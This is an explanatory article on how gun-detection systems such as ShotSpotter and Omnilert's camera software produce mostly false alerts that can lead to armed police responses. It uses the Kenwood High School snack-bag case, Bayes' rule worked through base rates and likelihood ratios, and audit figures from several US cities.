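# How machine alerts about rare threats lead police to stop, search and use force

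## The chain from a sensor to a police officer

A threat-detection system uses sensors and software to monitor a place for signs of a weapon, and sends an alert when it may have found one. Police departments and school districts in the United States buy these systems to learn about a gun sooner than they would from a phone call, ideally before anyone fires it. Real guns are rare among the things the sensors pick up, so most alerts are false. Most false alerts waste a little of somebody's time, but a few end with police pointing guns at unarmed people.

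On October 20, 2025, software connected to a security camera at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student's hand and the snack bag in it as a possible gun. School and police officials looked at the images and cancelled the alert within two minutes, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Armed police still came. Officers ordered four boys to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, according to the students' lawsuit as described in Simpson's *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (2026).

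An alert about a rare threat passes through as many as seven links: a sensor, a classifier with its threshold, review by the vendor's staff, review by local staff, notification of other people, dispatch, and an officer on the scene. Some systems lack one or two of these links, and the order can differ from place to place.

### Three kinds of detector

Acoustic gunshot sensors are microphones on lamp posts and buildings. According to *Gunshot Detection*, a guide by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, software compares any loud noise they pick up with the acoustic signature of a gunshot and works out the location from when the sound reached each sensor. The largest such system is ShotSpotter, made by SoundThinking. Its alerts give a time and a place but no suspect.

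Walk-through weapon scanners stand at the doors of schools, stadiums and hospitals. People walk between two pillars without emptying their pockets, sensors respond to the metal they carry, and software is meant to distinguish a gun from keys or a laptop. The alert points to one person or bag, and a guard is standing nearby.

Gun-detecting camera software examines footage from ordinary security cameras for objects that resemble firearms. The product used at Kenwood comes from the Virginia company Omnilert and runs on more than 7,000 cameras across the district's 165 schools (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). Its alert points to a person in an image, who may be far from anyone able to take a second look.

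### The seven links

Until an officer arrives, nobody in the chain can see or hear more than the sensor recorded. In New York, at least three ShotSpotter sensors have to pick up a gunshot-like sound before anything goes to a human analyst, according to the NYPD's own *ShotSpotter Impact and Use Policy* (2026). Three are needed because two arrival times place the source somewhere along a curve, and a third usually narrows the curve to a point. The Illinois Criminal Justice Information Authority's *Police Technology* estimates that a city typically needs 15 to 20 sensors per square mile. Distance, angle and light limit what a camera can record. No person acts at this stage, and the process stops here only if the sensors miss something.

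The classifier is the software that scores each sound or image, and the threshold is the score at which a flag goes forward. The vendor or the customer sets the threshold in advance. Lowering it flags more real guns but also more harmless objects, such as snack bags. Anything that scores below it is never sent to a person. At Kenwood, the software reported a 90% probability of a gun, according to a press release from the students' lawyers, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (*Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched*, 2026). That number is a score for one image, and it does not mean that nine in ten alerts with that score show a gun.

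The first person in the chain is an analyst at the vendor, SoundThinking. Analysts at its central Incident Review Center listen to a short clip and look at the waveform and the number of sensors that caught the sound. They then confirm or change the machine's classification, with a target of under 60 seconds, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*. In New York, the clip runs from one second before the sound to one second after it.

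The analysts dismiss most detections as something other than gunfire. Yet NCJA, an association of US criminal justice agencies, has published the company's statement that its analysts agree with the machine more than 90% of the time. Both can be true if the machine has already labelled most of the noises as harmless and the analysts are usually confirming that label.

New York's police asked ShotSpotter to send only definite classifications and not to post alerts of "probable gunfire", according to *Confidential document reveals key human role in gunshot tech*, a news report on an internal company document. Under that rule, an officer cannot tell whether the analyst was immediately convinced that a sound was gunfire or almost decided it wasn't.

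Omnilert's monitoring staff do the same job with pictures. Maryland's inspector general for education found that the company's monitoring had filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, Matthews reports. A vendor's reviewer can stop the process, since the customer receives no alert when the reviewer rejects a flag.

An employee of the school district or the police does the local review. In Baltimore County, staff of the district's Department of School Safety examine the image and either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it. A cancellation records the reviewer's decision that the alert is not a threat and needs no response. In New York, a member of NYPD Operations sees a gunshot alert on a screen and passes it on. The NYPD does not mention a second review of the sound, although the New York City Comptroller notes that police may also check street cameras near the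 location.

Software sends each alert to a list of people, so notification hardly looks like a decision. In Baltimore County the list includes principals and other staff, who receive alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, ten of them in the police department, according to the inspector general's findings as reported by The Baltimore Banner. The district's protocol gave principals nothing to decide, but a principal who received the alert had a picture of an apparent gun and could call someone about it.

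Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same software but sends its alerts only to the security team, which reviews them before it involves the police. "Principals are not security experts," the county's safety director, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner. Baltimore County reviews alerts and sends them to others at the same time, so when an alert is cancelled, it is already on people's phones.

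Dispatch is the step in which a call-taker or dispatcher turns a report into a coded incident and sends officers. At the NYPD, Operations notifies the Communications Section, where someone manually creates an event in the dispatch computer, and a radio dispatcher then assigns it to a patrol unit. Any of them could in principle ask a question or hold back the dispatch, but the New York City Comptroller found that the NYPD sent officers to all 940 of the alerts it received in June 2023. Alerts can also bypass the dispatcher, since SoundThinking delivers them to patrol officers' smartphones and car computers as well as to dispatch centres (SoundThinking, 2023).

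At Kenwood the alert reached the police by an irregular route. The principal contacted the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. The first patrol officer to arrive was responding to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon", which included nothing about the camera, the software or the cancellation of the alert.

That officer is the first person in the chain to see the flagged student directly and the last who can stop the process, by watching from a distance, asking a question or keeping a gun holstered. Until then, the officer knows only what has been passed along the chain. According to Simpson, the officers who went to Kenwood had not seen the cancellation of the alert.

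### Counting hits and false alarms

Four quantities describe a detector's performance. The base rate is the share of the cases it examines in which the threat is present. Sensitivity is the share of real threats that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of alerts that are real threats. In the invented example below, a detector examines 10,010 people, ten of whom carry a gun.

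| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No gun | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Total | 109 | 9,901 | 10,010 |

The base rate is 10 in 10,010, or about 0.1%. Sensitivity is 9 in 10, or 90%, and the false-alarm rate is 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Precision is 9 in 109, or about 8%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that this detector finds 90% of guns and raises a false alarm for only 1% of harmless people. Even so, about 11 of every 12 alerts would be false. Bayes' rule, the formula that relates these quantities, shows why.

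Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate are calculated from the rows of the table, and precision from a column. Police and schools mostly see the numbers in that column. They know how many alerts they received and what came of them, but they seldom learn how many guns went undetected, and they cannot calculate sensitivity without that number.

Precision also depends on the stage at which it is measured. In Baltimore County, the vendor reviewed the software's flags and passed about 4% of them to the district, and fewer than 1% of those alerts required a call to the police. If the two figures cover the same period, fewer than about 4 in every 10,000 flags required a call.

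The false-positive rate also depends on what counts as a threat. According to the students' lawsuit, more than 99% of the district's alerts were false positives. Matthews objects that some of those alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Stoddard told The Baltimore Banner that Charles County had had no false positives, but in the same interview he described contacting parents whose children had been playing with toy weapons. An alert about a toy gun is arguably correct for software that searches for the shape of a gun, but it is false for a police officer deciding whether to draw a weapon. Gunfire alerts can be hard to verify because a shot may leave no trace, and New York's police could neither confirm nor rule out gunfire for most of theirs.

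### Coercive responses and three kinds of failure

A coercive response is a use of police authority over a person, such as a stop, an order at gunpoint, handcuffing, a search or a shooting. Sending a patrol car to look at an empty street corner is not coercive, so a count of false alerts gives little idea of how many people the police stopped because of them. Police can also coerce people whom no detector flagged. One student's hand set off the Kenwood alert, but according to the lawsuit, the police handcuffed and searched all four boys.

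Three separate failures can contribute to such an outcome, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The detector can flag a harmless object, as it did at Kenwood, or miss a real gun. Omnilert's software was running at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 but issued no alert before a student opened fire, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*; the company has said that the gunman was not close enough to the cameras. In October 2026 a school district in Michigan said that its weapon detection system had not gone off when a student brought in a loaded gun, according to *Kalamazoo Public Schools* (Escalante and White, 2026). Misses give schools a reason to want a lower alert threshold, which produces more false alerts.

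A reviewer may pass on the detector's error. Omnilert's staff did this at Kenwood, and the company defends the decision. Its spokesman, Blake Mitchell, told The Baltimore Banner that the image "closely resembled a gun being held" and that most people would still take it for one. When the police showed the image to Taki Allen, the student in it, he said that it looked like a bag of chips. The officials who cancelled the alert reached the same view within two minutes, which suggests that the material was good enough to judge correctly. But a cautious reviewer with a doubtful picture might well forward it to someone who knows the school, assuming that this person can cancel the alert.

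A correct cancellation may fail to stop the response to an alert, as happened at Kenwood. According to the plaintiffs' account in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, the principal sent the school resource officer a screenshot of the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation, without checking whether the alert was still active. A screenshot does not update when someone cancels the alert. A better classifier would have helped only by giving people fewer alerts to cancel, and a more careful reviewer would not have helped, since the reviewers had already reached the right answer.

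The company and the district both said afterwards that the technology had worked as intended, and the police said that their officers had responded appropriately "based on the information provided at the time". Each statement may be accurate about its own part of the chain, but none covers how information passed between the people who cancelled the alert and the officers who drew their guns.

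## Why most alerts about rare threats are false

Even a very good detector would produce far more false alerts, like the one at Kenwood, than true ones. Almost everyone it examines is unarmed, so a small error rate among those people produces more alerts than the real guns do. The ratio of false to true alerts depends on the base rate, the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate.

### From counts to a formula

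In an invented example, one in every 100,000 people who enter a building carries a gun. A detector at the door flags 90% of the people with guns and 5% of the people without them. For every 100,000 people who enter, it produces about 5,000 false alerts (5% of 99,999) and an average of 0.9 true alerts. Its precision, the share of alerts that are true, is therefore about 0.018%, or one in roughly 5,600.

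Suppose the manufacturer then cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1%. The detector now raises about 100 false alerts for every 0.9 true ones, so its precision is about 0.9%, fifty times better than before. More than 99 of every 100 alerts are still false. At a school with 1,000 entries a day and 180 school days a year, the guards would deal with about one false alert a day, down from fifty with the first detector, and see one or two true alerts a year.

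Bayes' rule is the same calculation written with probabilities. The chance that a person at the door has a gun and sets off the detector is the base rate times the sensitivity. The chance that a person has no gun and sets it off anyway is the share of harmless people times the false-alarm rate. Every alert comes from one of these two groups, so precision is the first product divided by the sum of both:

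precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

For the improved detector, the first product is 0.00001 × 0.9, or 0.000009. The second is 0.99999 × 0.001, or almost exactly 0.001, which is 111 times as large. Even if the detector caught every gun, its precision would rise only from 0.89% to 0.99%.

Axelsson made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), about software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. The paper's example is a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If the software caught both intrusions and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless events, about 66% of its alarms would be true. Lowering the detection rate to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%. But if the software wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless events, only about 2%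 of its alarms would be true, even if it still caught every intrusion.

Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms. Several detectors in published tests of the time had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high for this imaginary network. Somewhere between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would have been genuine. Axelsson assumed the number of intrusions rather than measuring it, and a school entrance differs from a computer network. But the same formula applies to both, and a gun at a school door is probably rarer than an intrusion in Axelsson's logs.

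The base-rate fallacy is judging an alert only by how good the detector is and forgetting how rare the threat is. Experts make this mistake too. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the usual example of breast cancer screening, in which 1% of the women have cancer, and a mammogram detects 80% of cancers but wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. Only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer, yet physicians who estimate that number often give the test's sensitivity, 80%, instead.

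### Odds and likelihood ratios

When evidence arrives in stages, as it does between a sensor and a police officer, Bayes' rule is easier to use with odds. The odds of a gun are the chance that there is one divided by the chance that there isn't. One gun per 100,000 entries means odds of 1 to 99,999. The likelihood ratio of an alert is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, and the rule becomes a multiplication:

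odds after the alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

The improved detector has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.001, or 900. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99,999 by 900 gives odds of 900 to 99,999, or about 1 to 111, which is again a probability of about 0.9%.

The alert is strong evidence because it multiplies the odds of a gun by 900. The probability of a gun is still small after the alert because the starting odds were so low. If a credible tip had already raised the chance of a gun to 1 in 100, the same alert would raise it to about 90%. The base rate also matters a great deal, and hardly anyone knows it exactly. In a building where one entrant in 1,000 carries a gun, the improved detector's precision would be 47%. Alerts are therefore useful evidence, but when nothing else supports an alert, the person who set it off is usually harmless.

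The formula can also show how good a detector would have to be. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates this for tools that predict which defendants will commit a violent crime before their trial. At a base rate of 1%, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to be right half the time and 891 to be right nine times in ten. At 3%, it needs about 32 to be right half the time, and Pollanen puts the existing tools at between 2 and 6. At the invented school door, a flag would need a ratio of 99,999 to be right half the time. A detector that finds 90% of guns would reach that ratio only if it flagged no more than nine in every million harmless people.

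### What a reviewer adds

In the next example, a person checks every alert from the improved detector. This reviewer, also hypothetical, passes on 95% of the alerts about real guns and 5% of the false alerts, and cancels the rest. The table covers 20 million entries so that the gun counts are whole numbers.

| | With a gun | Without a gun | Share with a gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 200 | 19,999,800 | 0.001% |
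| The detector flags | 180 | 20,000 | 0.9% |
| The reviewer passes | 171 | 1,000 | 15% |
| The reviewer cancels | 9 | 19,000 | 0.05% |

When the reviewer passes an alert, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19, which raises the probability of a gun from 0.9% to about 15%. When the reviewer cancels an alert, the ratio is 1/19, which lowers the probability to about 0.05%, or roughly one in 2,100. The reviewer removes 19,000 false alerts but also cancels nine alerts for real guns. The detector had already missed another 20 guns.

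About six in seven of the alerts that a competent reviewer passes are still false. The reviewer also cancels some true alerts, and the subject of a cancelled alert is still almost fifty times as likely to have a gun as a random person at the door. But if police sent armed officers to every cancelled alert in this example, the officers would confront about 2,100 harmless people for each gun they found.

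### Two checks of the same picture

Agreement from a second reviewer with the same record would raise the probability from 15% to about 76% if the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, because the odds would be multiplied by 19 again. But the mistakes of two people looking at one blurred image are almost certainly related. Both see the same dark corner, awkward angle and glint of light on a snack bag, so a harmless picture that fooled the first reviewer is much more likely than other pictures to fool the second.

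The likelihood ratio for the second check must be calculated from the pictures that the first reviewer has already passed. Suppose the second reviewer passes 168 of the 171 real guns among them, and 600 of the 1,000 harmless pictures instead of 50. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.6, and the probability of a gun rises from 15% to only 22%. The second reviewer can still pass only 5% of false alerts overall, if most of those mistakes fall on pictures that the first reviewer also got wrong. If the two reviewers always agreed, the probability would stay at 15%.

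When two reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weak evidence, but a cancellation by one of them loses little of its value as evidence. In the same example, the second reviewer cancels 400 harmless pictures and three with guns that the first had passed, so a picture on which they disagree has a probability of under 1% of showing a gun. If the reviewers were independent, the probability would be 0.9%. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the vendor's reviewers in the Kenwood case passed the image, and school and police officials then cancelled the alert. The two groups evidently did not make identical errors, and the cancellation was the more informative judgment.

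The software and the first reviewer are not independent either. The only harmless pictures reviewers see are those the software has mistaken for guns, which are the ones that look most like guns. Testing reviewers on ordinary pictures of corridors would therefore give an error rate that is too low. The right rate for the formula is their error rate on flagged pictures, which is what the 5% in the example represents.

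Software that checks the same scene several times has this problem too. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) describes a system that reads a licence plate in each video frame and takes a vote among the readings. Voting raised the number of clips in which the system read the plate correctly from 22 to 27 out of 33. In most of the other six, the software misread the plate in almost every frame, for instance by confusing a 5 with an S, so voting could not correct the error.

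The same system did much better with fire and smoke. When Dumitru and Spînu required a detection to persist over several frames before raising an alarm, the number of harmless clips with a false alarm fell from 13 of 25 to 1 of 25. The system still detected 23 of the 24 clips with fire or smoke, down from all 24. The test was small, but the two results are consistent. Requiring repeated detections removes errors that come and go between frames, but not errors with a lasting cause, such as a student holding a bag at the same angle for several seconds.

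Adding a second detector with a different design can help, because it may make different mistakes, but it can also make things worse. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with a combination of several. If 1% of the images are AI-generated, 57% of the single detector's alerts are correct, compared with 13% of the combination's, because the combination's false-alarm rate is more than nine times as high. The important figure is how many harmless cases the whole system flags, which can't be judged from the number of detectors.

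### The flags in Baltimore County

Omnilert's reviewers stopped 96% of the software's flags from Baltimore County's cameras, and fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded needed the police. Matthews reports that the second figure covers November 2023 to November 2025. If reviewers also stopped 96% of flags over those two years, fewer than four in every 10,000 flags needed the police.

The Banner reported that district staff received thousands of alerts over that time. If that means at least 2,000, the software must have raised at least 50,000 flags, or about 70 a day. If the vendor's reviewers had not screened the flags first, the school safety office would have had 25 times as many pictures to look at.

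A false-alarm rate means little unless the vendor gives its unit. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras. If each supplied one image per second, which is only an assumption, the software would examine about 820 million images a day, and its 70 daily flags would amount to one per 12 million images. The same software could have a tiny false-alarm rate per image, a modest rate per camera per month, and a high rate per real gun. Axelsson had the same difficulty with computer logs, where one has to decide how many records make up a single event before calculating any rates.

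The 9,996 flags in every 10,000 include replicas, so the software did not misidentify an object in all of them. Omnilert's *Experts Share the Value of AI Security Technology* lists some of what reviewers dismissed: police and school resource officers, cadets in the military training programme ROTC, props for plays, and students playing Senior Assassin, a game with toy guns. A police officer's pistol is a real gun, so the software is right to flag it, and a stage rifle has the shape of a gun. Reviewers dismiss both because nobody is in danger, not because the software mistook a hand or a bag for a gun.

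Calculating a misidentification rate would require sorting the dismissed flags by what the pictures showed, but the 96% figure combines them all. The number of alerts that required police also isn't a count of dangerous guns, because a convincing replica may call for police, and reviewers may have dismissed a real gun without anyone finding out. The figures do measure how much filtering the software's flags needed and how rarely a flag led to a situation that required police.

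### High accuracy with low precision

Omnilert's article also quotes the inspector general, Richard Henry, as saying on the radio that "this system works 100% of the time". That can be true even though reviewers dismiss 96% of the flags, if "works" means that the software flags gun-like shapes and people then check them. We can't infer from it how many alerts involve a dangerous gun.

Accuracy in the technical sense is the share of all cases, harmless and dangerous, that a detector classifies correctly. When nearly every case is harmless, accuracy mostly measures how often the detector doesn't flag harmless people. The improved detector at the hypothetical school door is 99.9% accurate, but only 0.9% of its alerts are correct. The original is 95% accurate and produces more than 5,000 false alerts for each true one. A detector that never issued an alert would be more accurate than either,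 at 99.999%, because nearly everyone is harmless. Interpreting an accuracy figure, such as SoundThinking's claim of 97% for ShotSpotter, therefore requires knowing which cases the company counted.

Precision can also mislead when weapons are more common in the test than in real use. Dumitru and Spînu's weapon detector had a precision of 94.3% and found 90.2% of the weapons in 2,191 test images, but only 444 of those images had no weapon. At a real entrance, most images would have no weapon. If just one of the 444 weapon-free images had set off the detector, its false-alarm rate would be about 0.2%. At that rate, with one weapon per 100,000 images, precision would drop to about 0.4%.

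The test is also too small to establish the rates that matter. Even if none of the 444 images had caused a false alarm, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.7%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that a detector flags no more than nine harmless images in a million, a tester would have to run it on more than 300,000 harmless images without a false alarm. For live video, Dumitru and Spînu add a stricter filter and a check over several frames, which should make the detector perform better than the still images suggest, but they would need a similarly large test to show by how much.

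### What a score of 90% means

The 90% that the students' lawsuit reports for the Kenwood image is a score. Such scores usually come from the last step of a neural network, where a standard function called softmax converts the network's raw numbers, one for each possible label, into positive numbers that add up to one. The results obey the basic rules of probability, but *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) points out that this does not make them reliable, and gives an example of a network whose scores were too close to zero and one.

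A detector's scores are calibrated if they match how often the object is really there. For example, about 80% of the pictures that score 0.8 should show the object. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detection, notes that developers usually check calibration under the conditions in which they trained the detector, and that it often fails under other conditions. A detector may lose its calibration when it is used in a new school with different cameras and lighting.

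When the base rate changes, a calibrated score no longer matches the actual probability, even if the pictures look exactly the same. Suppose a developer calibrates a gun detector on a collection in which half of the pictures show a gun. The odds of a gun start even, and a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, so the picture multiplies the odds by 9 (its likelihood ratio). At the school door in the invented example, the odds start at 1 to 99,999. The same picture with the same score raises them to 9 to 99,999, a probability of about 0.009%.

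The same problem arises in other fields, with less extreme numbers. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) considers a detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human-written ones. Its flags are right 95% of the time when half the essays are AI-written, but only about 16% of the time when one in a hundred is. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) examines 30 medical image tasks and finds that a change in the base rate can leave software poorly calibrated, with an unsuitable threshold and misleading performance figures, even when sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases the software correctly leaves alone) stay the same.

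A developer who knows the base rate can rescale the scores. The screen might then show 1% where it used to show 90%, which would be closer to the true chance of a gun and might make a principal less alarmed. Rescaling would not make the detector better at telling guns from bags. Pollanen proves that it does not change likelihood ratios, because the pictures stay in the same order and a threshold on the new scale selects the same pictures as the corresponding threshold on the old scale.

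The meaning of Omnilert's 90% score depends on which pictures the company used to calibrate it, if it calibrated it at all. The district's record makes it hard to believe that the score is the true probability of a dangerous gun. If it were, and alerts typically scored anywhere near 90%, far more than 1% of the forwarded alerts should have needed the police.

### Moving the threshold

A higher threshold means fewer false alerts but more missed guns. The next table shows both counts for the invented detector at three thresholds, again over 20 million entries with 200 guns among them.

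| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Guns missed | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 2 | 1,000,000 | 0.02% |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 20 | 20,000 | 0.9% |
| High | 60% | 0.005% | 80 | 1,000 | 11% |

At the middle setting, the detector finds 60 more guns than at the high setting but gives 19,000 more false alerts, or about 320 for each extra gun. At the low setting, it finds only 18 more guns than at the middle setting but gives 980,000 more false alerts, or more than 54,000 for each extra gun. The high setting already finds the guns that are easiest to recognize, and the last few look so much like ordinary objects that the detector can find them only by flagging great numbers of those objects too. The best setting depends on how much harm a missed gun and a false alert each cause.

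Engineers draw this trade-off as a ROC curve, with sensitivity on one axis and the false-alarm rate on the other. The curve is useful for comparing detectors, but it leaves out the base rate. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites earlier work on this point. The same curve can describe a detector whose alerts are usually right in a hospital laboratory and one whose alerts are almost always wrong at a school entrance.

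Dumitru and Spînu's results for fire and smoke in still images show how stricter filtering can increase missed detections. Filters for confidence, size and colour cut the false-alarm rate from 19.4% to 8.9%, but the share of fires that the system detected also fell, from 89.7% to 53.6%. The likelihood ratio therefore rose only from about 4.6 to 6. The filters were meant to work together with the check over several frames, which removed most false alarms on video and missed only one more fire. That check used information from additional frames, while the filters used a single image and mostly reduced false alarms by rejecting more alerts, including correct ones.

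Making a system stricter also has diminishing returns. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) analyses systems that flag a person for matching several items on a list of suspicious attributes. Requiring more matches reduces false flags very quickly at first, but after a while the real targets also fail to match enough items, and precision improves slowly or levels off. In theory, precision approaches 100% if the required number of matches keeps rising, but by then the system flags almost nobody.

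## Acoustic gunshot detection and what audits found

ShotSpotter has a longer public record than most threat detectors because several US cities have recorded what officers found after its alerts. Audits of those records usually show that officers found evidence of a shooting after fewer than one in six alerts. That figure is a lower limit on the system's precision, since a real gunshot can leave no evidence. Critics and defenders disagree mostly about how much higher the true precision is.

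### From a bang to an alert

When someone fires a gun, the gas leaving the barrel makes a sudden loud sound called the muzzle blast. *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues, 2021), written by engineers at the company that makes ShotSpotter, explains how the system detects this sound. Software on each sensor searches for pulses, which are sharp rises in loudness after about 50 milliseconds of relative quiet. It records the time of each pulse from a GPS clock and measures the power, shape and frequencies of the next quarter of a second. Buildings muffle and reflect the blast, so the software has to accept a wide range of sounds at this stage. The company, then also called ShotSpotter, said its sensors picked up 500 million pulses on July 3 and 4, 2022.

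The differences between arrival times give the location. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second at 20 °C, so if a bang reaches one sensor a tenth of a second before another, its source is about 34 metres closer to the first. For any two sensors:

distance to sensor 2 − distance to sensor 1 = speed of sound × (arrival time at 2 − arrival time at 1)

The points that satisfy this equation form a hyperbola. With three sensors, the hyperbolas sometimes cross at two points, and a fourth sensor shows which one is the source. Additional sensors also help the software discard echoes. A sound that has bounced off a wall arrives late, so its timing doesn't fit the location calculated from the other sensors.

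To classify a sound, the software uses two seconds of audio from each of the two nearest sensors. It turns each clip into a picture made of 19 tiles, which include the waveform, the frequencies and a map of the sensors that picked up the sound. ResNet, a neural network designed to recognize images, classifies the two pictures separately. Calhoun and colleagues combine the two results to make missed gunshots as unlikely as possible, which tends to increase false alarms.

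Some of the tiles show the time of day and recent incidents nearby. That is reasonable, because a bang is more likely to be gunfire where gunfire is common. But if the software counts its own past alerts as incidents, a false alert could make the next bang on the same street seem more likely to be a shot.

The company trained the network on recordings that its human reviewers had labelled. Calhoun and colleagues write that the vast majority of these labels could not be checked against ground truth, such as a shell casing or a video, and they expect some to be wrong. The network therefore learned to imitate the reviewers' judgments, including any mistakes they make consistently, so a reviewer's later agreement with it is weaker evidence that it is right than an independent check would be.

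Reviewers then listen to the sounds that the software has not rejected. According to SoundThinking, gunfire tends to have a steady rhythm with pulses of equal strength, while firecrackers are irregular and overlap. The New York City Comptroller found that in June 2023, alerts reached the police an average of 43 seconds after the sound, and that officers left 50 seconds later and arrived after another three minutes.

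### What officers found

The largest audit, the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), covers 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. According to the outcome codes that officers reported afterwards, 4,556 of those alerts led to a criminal case on a charge that probably involved a gun.

The report's summary gives this as 9.1% of police responses, and news outlets such as BridgeDetroit repeat the figure. That is the share of all 50,176 alerts, including 8,346 with no recorded outcome. Among the 41,830 with a recorded outcome, the share was 10.9%. The second figure is probably fairer, because a missing outcome doesn't mean that officers searched and found nothing. The analysts also kept about 8,400 events tagged as duplicates. The similar totals suggest, but don't prove, that these are mostly the events without an outcome.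 If they are, the 9.1% figure counts many incidents more than once.

Neither percentage is exactly the share of alerts triggered by real gunfire. The list of charges includes illegal possession, so a case could count even if nobody had fired. Real gunfire could also go uncounted, because officers closed 70.5% of the alerts with a recorded outcome under a code for miscellaneous police service, which doesn't distinguish a firecracker from a shooting that left no trace.

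The MacArthur Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, had already analysed Chicago's alerts from July 2019 to April 2021. *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, reports the group's finding that 86% of alerts led to no crime report and 89% to no report of a gun crime. The group's lawyers published the analysis in a court brief supporting a defendant who wanted a hearing on whether ShotSpotter evidence was reliable. The Inspector General reached a similar result using the same dispatch database and largely the same months, so the agreement shows that both groups counted correctly but adds little evidence about how often the alerts were right.

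New York's auditors reviewed alerts from July and September 2022 and the first six months of 2023. They counted an alert as confirmed if officers found a gun, ballistic evidence, video, a victim or an eyewitness, if officers made an arrest at the scene, or if someone called 911 to report a shooting. By this standard, police confirmed 8% to 20% of alerts each month. In June 2023 they confirmed 122 of 940 alerts, classed 47 as unfounded and left 771 unconfirmed. Officers spent about 427 hours at the scenes of the unfounded and unconfirmed alerts if one officer went to each, or twice that if two did.

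Counting a 911 call as confirmation is generous, because callers can also mistake fireworks for gunfire. There were separate 911 calls for 89 of the 122 confirmed shootings. But the police department objected that its records show only what officers found on the first visit, and that detectives may confirm some shootings later. The department doesn't track those later confirmations, so their number is unknown.

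Durham, North Carolina, tried ShotSpotter in three square miles of the city for a year from December 2022. *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* (Cook and Soliman, 2024) compared the alerts with 911 calls from the same area. Officers confirmed a shooting after 169 of 1,039 alerts and 209 of 622 calls. They confirmed 45% of the incidents reported by both sources, but 9% of those reported only by ShotSpotter. Still, the ShotSpotter-only alerts led police to 73 confirmed shootings that nobody had called in, about a quarter of all confirmed shootings in the area.

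The Durham evaluation also gives some idea of what share of shootings the system detects. ShotSpotter issued alerts for 26 of the 52 shootings in which someone was hit, while residents called 911 about 50 of them. Some of the misses occurred because the sensors aren't meant to detect shots indoors or inside cars. Eight of the 26 misses were plain failures: four shootings produced no signal, a reviewer mistook gunfire for something else in three, and one alert gave the wrong location. Even if the other 18 shootings were all undetectable, the system caught 26 of the 34 it could have detected, or 76%.

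*FY21*, by Mares, Murphy and Maier, covers alerts in St. Louis from January 2021 to September 2025. Two of the three work for the city's police. The study groups alerts and calls about the same gunfire into incidents and counts those with a crime report number, which usually means that officers found a victim or damaged property. Of 50,371 incidents with a ShotSpotter alert, 3,062 had a report number after the first response.

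*Causal Analysis of an Acoustic Gunshot Detection System* (Kinsman and colleagues, 2026) examined the first deployment in Detroit, using police records up to November 2022. Two of the researchers told The Conversation (2026) that officers recovered at least one firearm after 798 of 5,853 alerts and made an arrest after two alerts. Finding so many guns but arresting almost nobody is odd, and the records of either firearms or arrests may be incomplete. Tian An Wong, one of the two researchers, doesn't think arrest rates are the right measure of the system's success.

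Detroit's police chief replied in the Detroit Free Press' *Detroit police chief ShotSpotter belongs in our strategy* (2026) that the study covered a period before the full roll-out. That is a fair objection to using the study as a guide to the present system, but more recent police data point to a similar level of physical evidence. Officers recovered shell casings in just over 12% of incidents, according to Route Fifty's *As Detroit weighs renewal, ShotSpotter data raises cost-benefit questions* (2026).

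| Source | City and period | What counted | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Office of Inspector General | Chicago, 2020–21 | Criminal case probably involving a gun | 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome |
| MacArthur Justice Center | Chicago, 2019–21 | Any criminal case report | 14% |
| New York City Comptroller | New York, June 2023 | Physical evidence, video, victim, witness, arrest or 911 call | 13% |
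| Cook and Soliman | Durham, 2022–23 | Evidence of a shooting and a crime report | 16% |
| Mares and colleagues | St. Louis, 2021–25 | Crime report number after the first response | 6% of incidents |
| Kinsman and colleagues | Detroit, to November 2022 | At least one firearm recovered | 14% |

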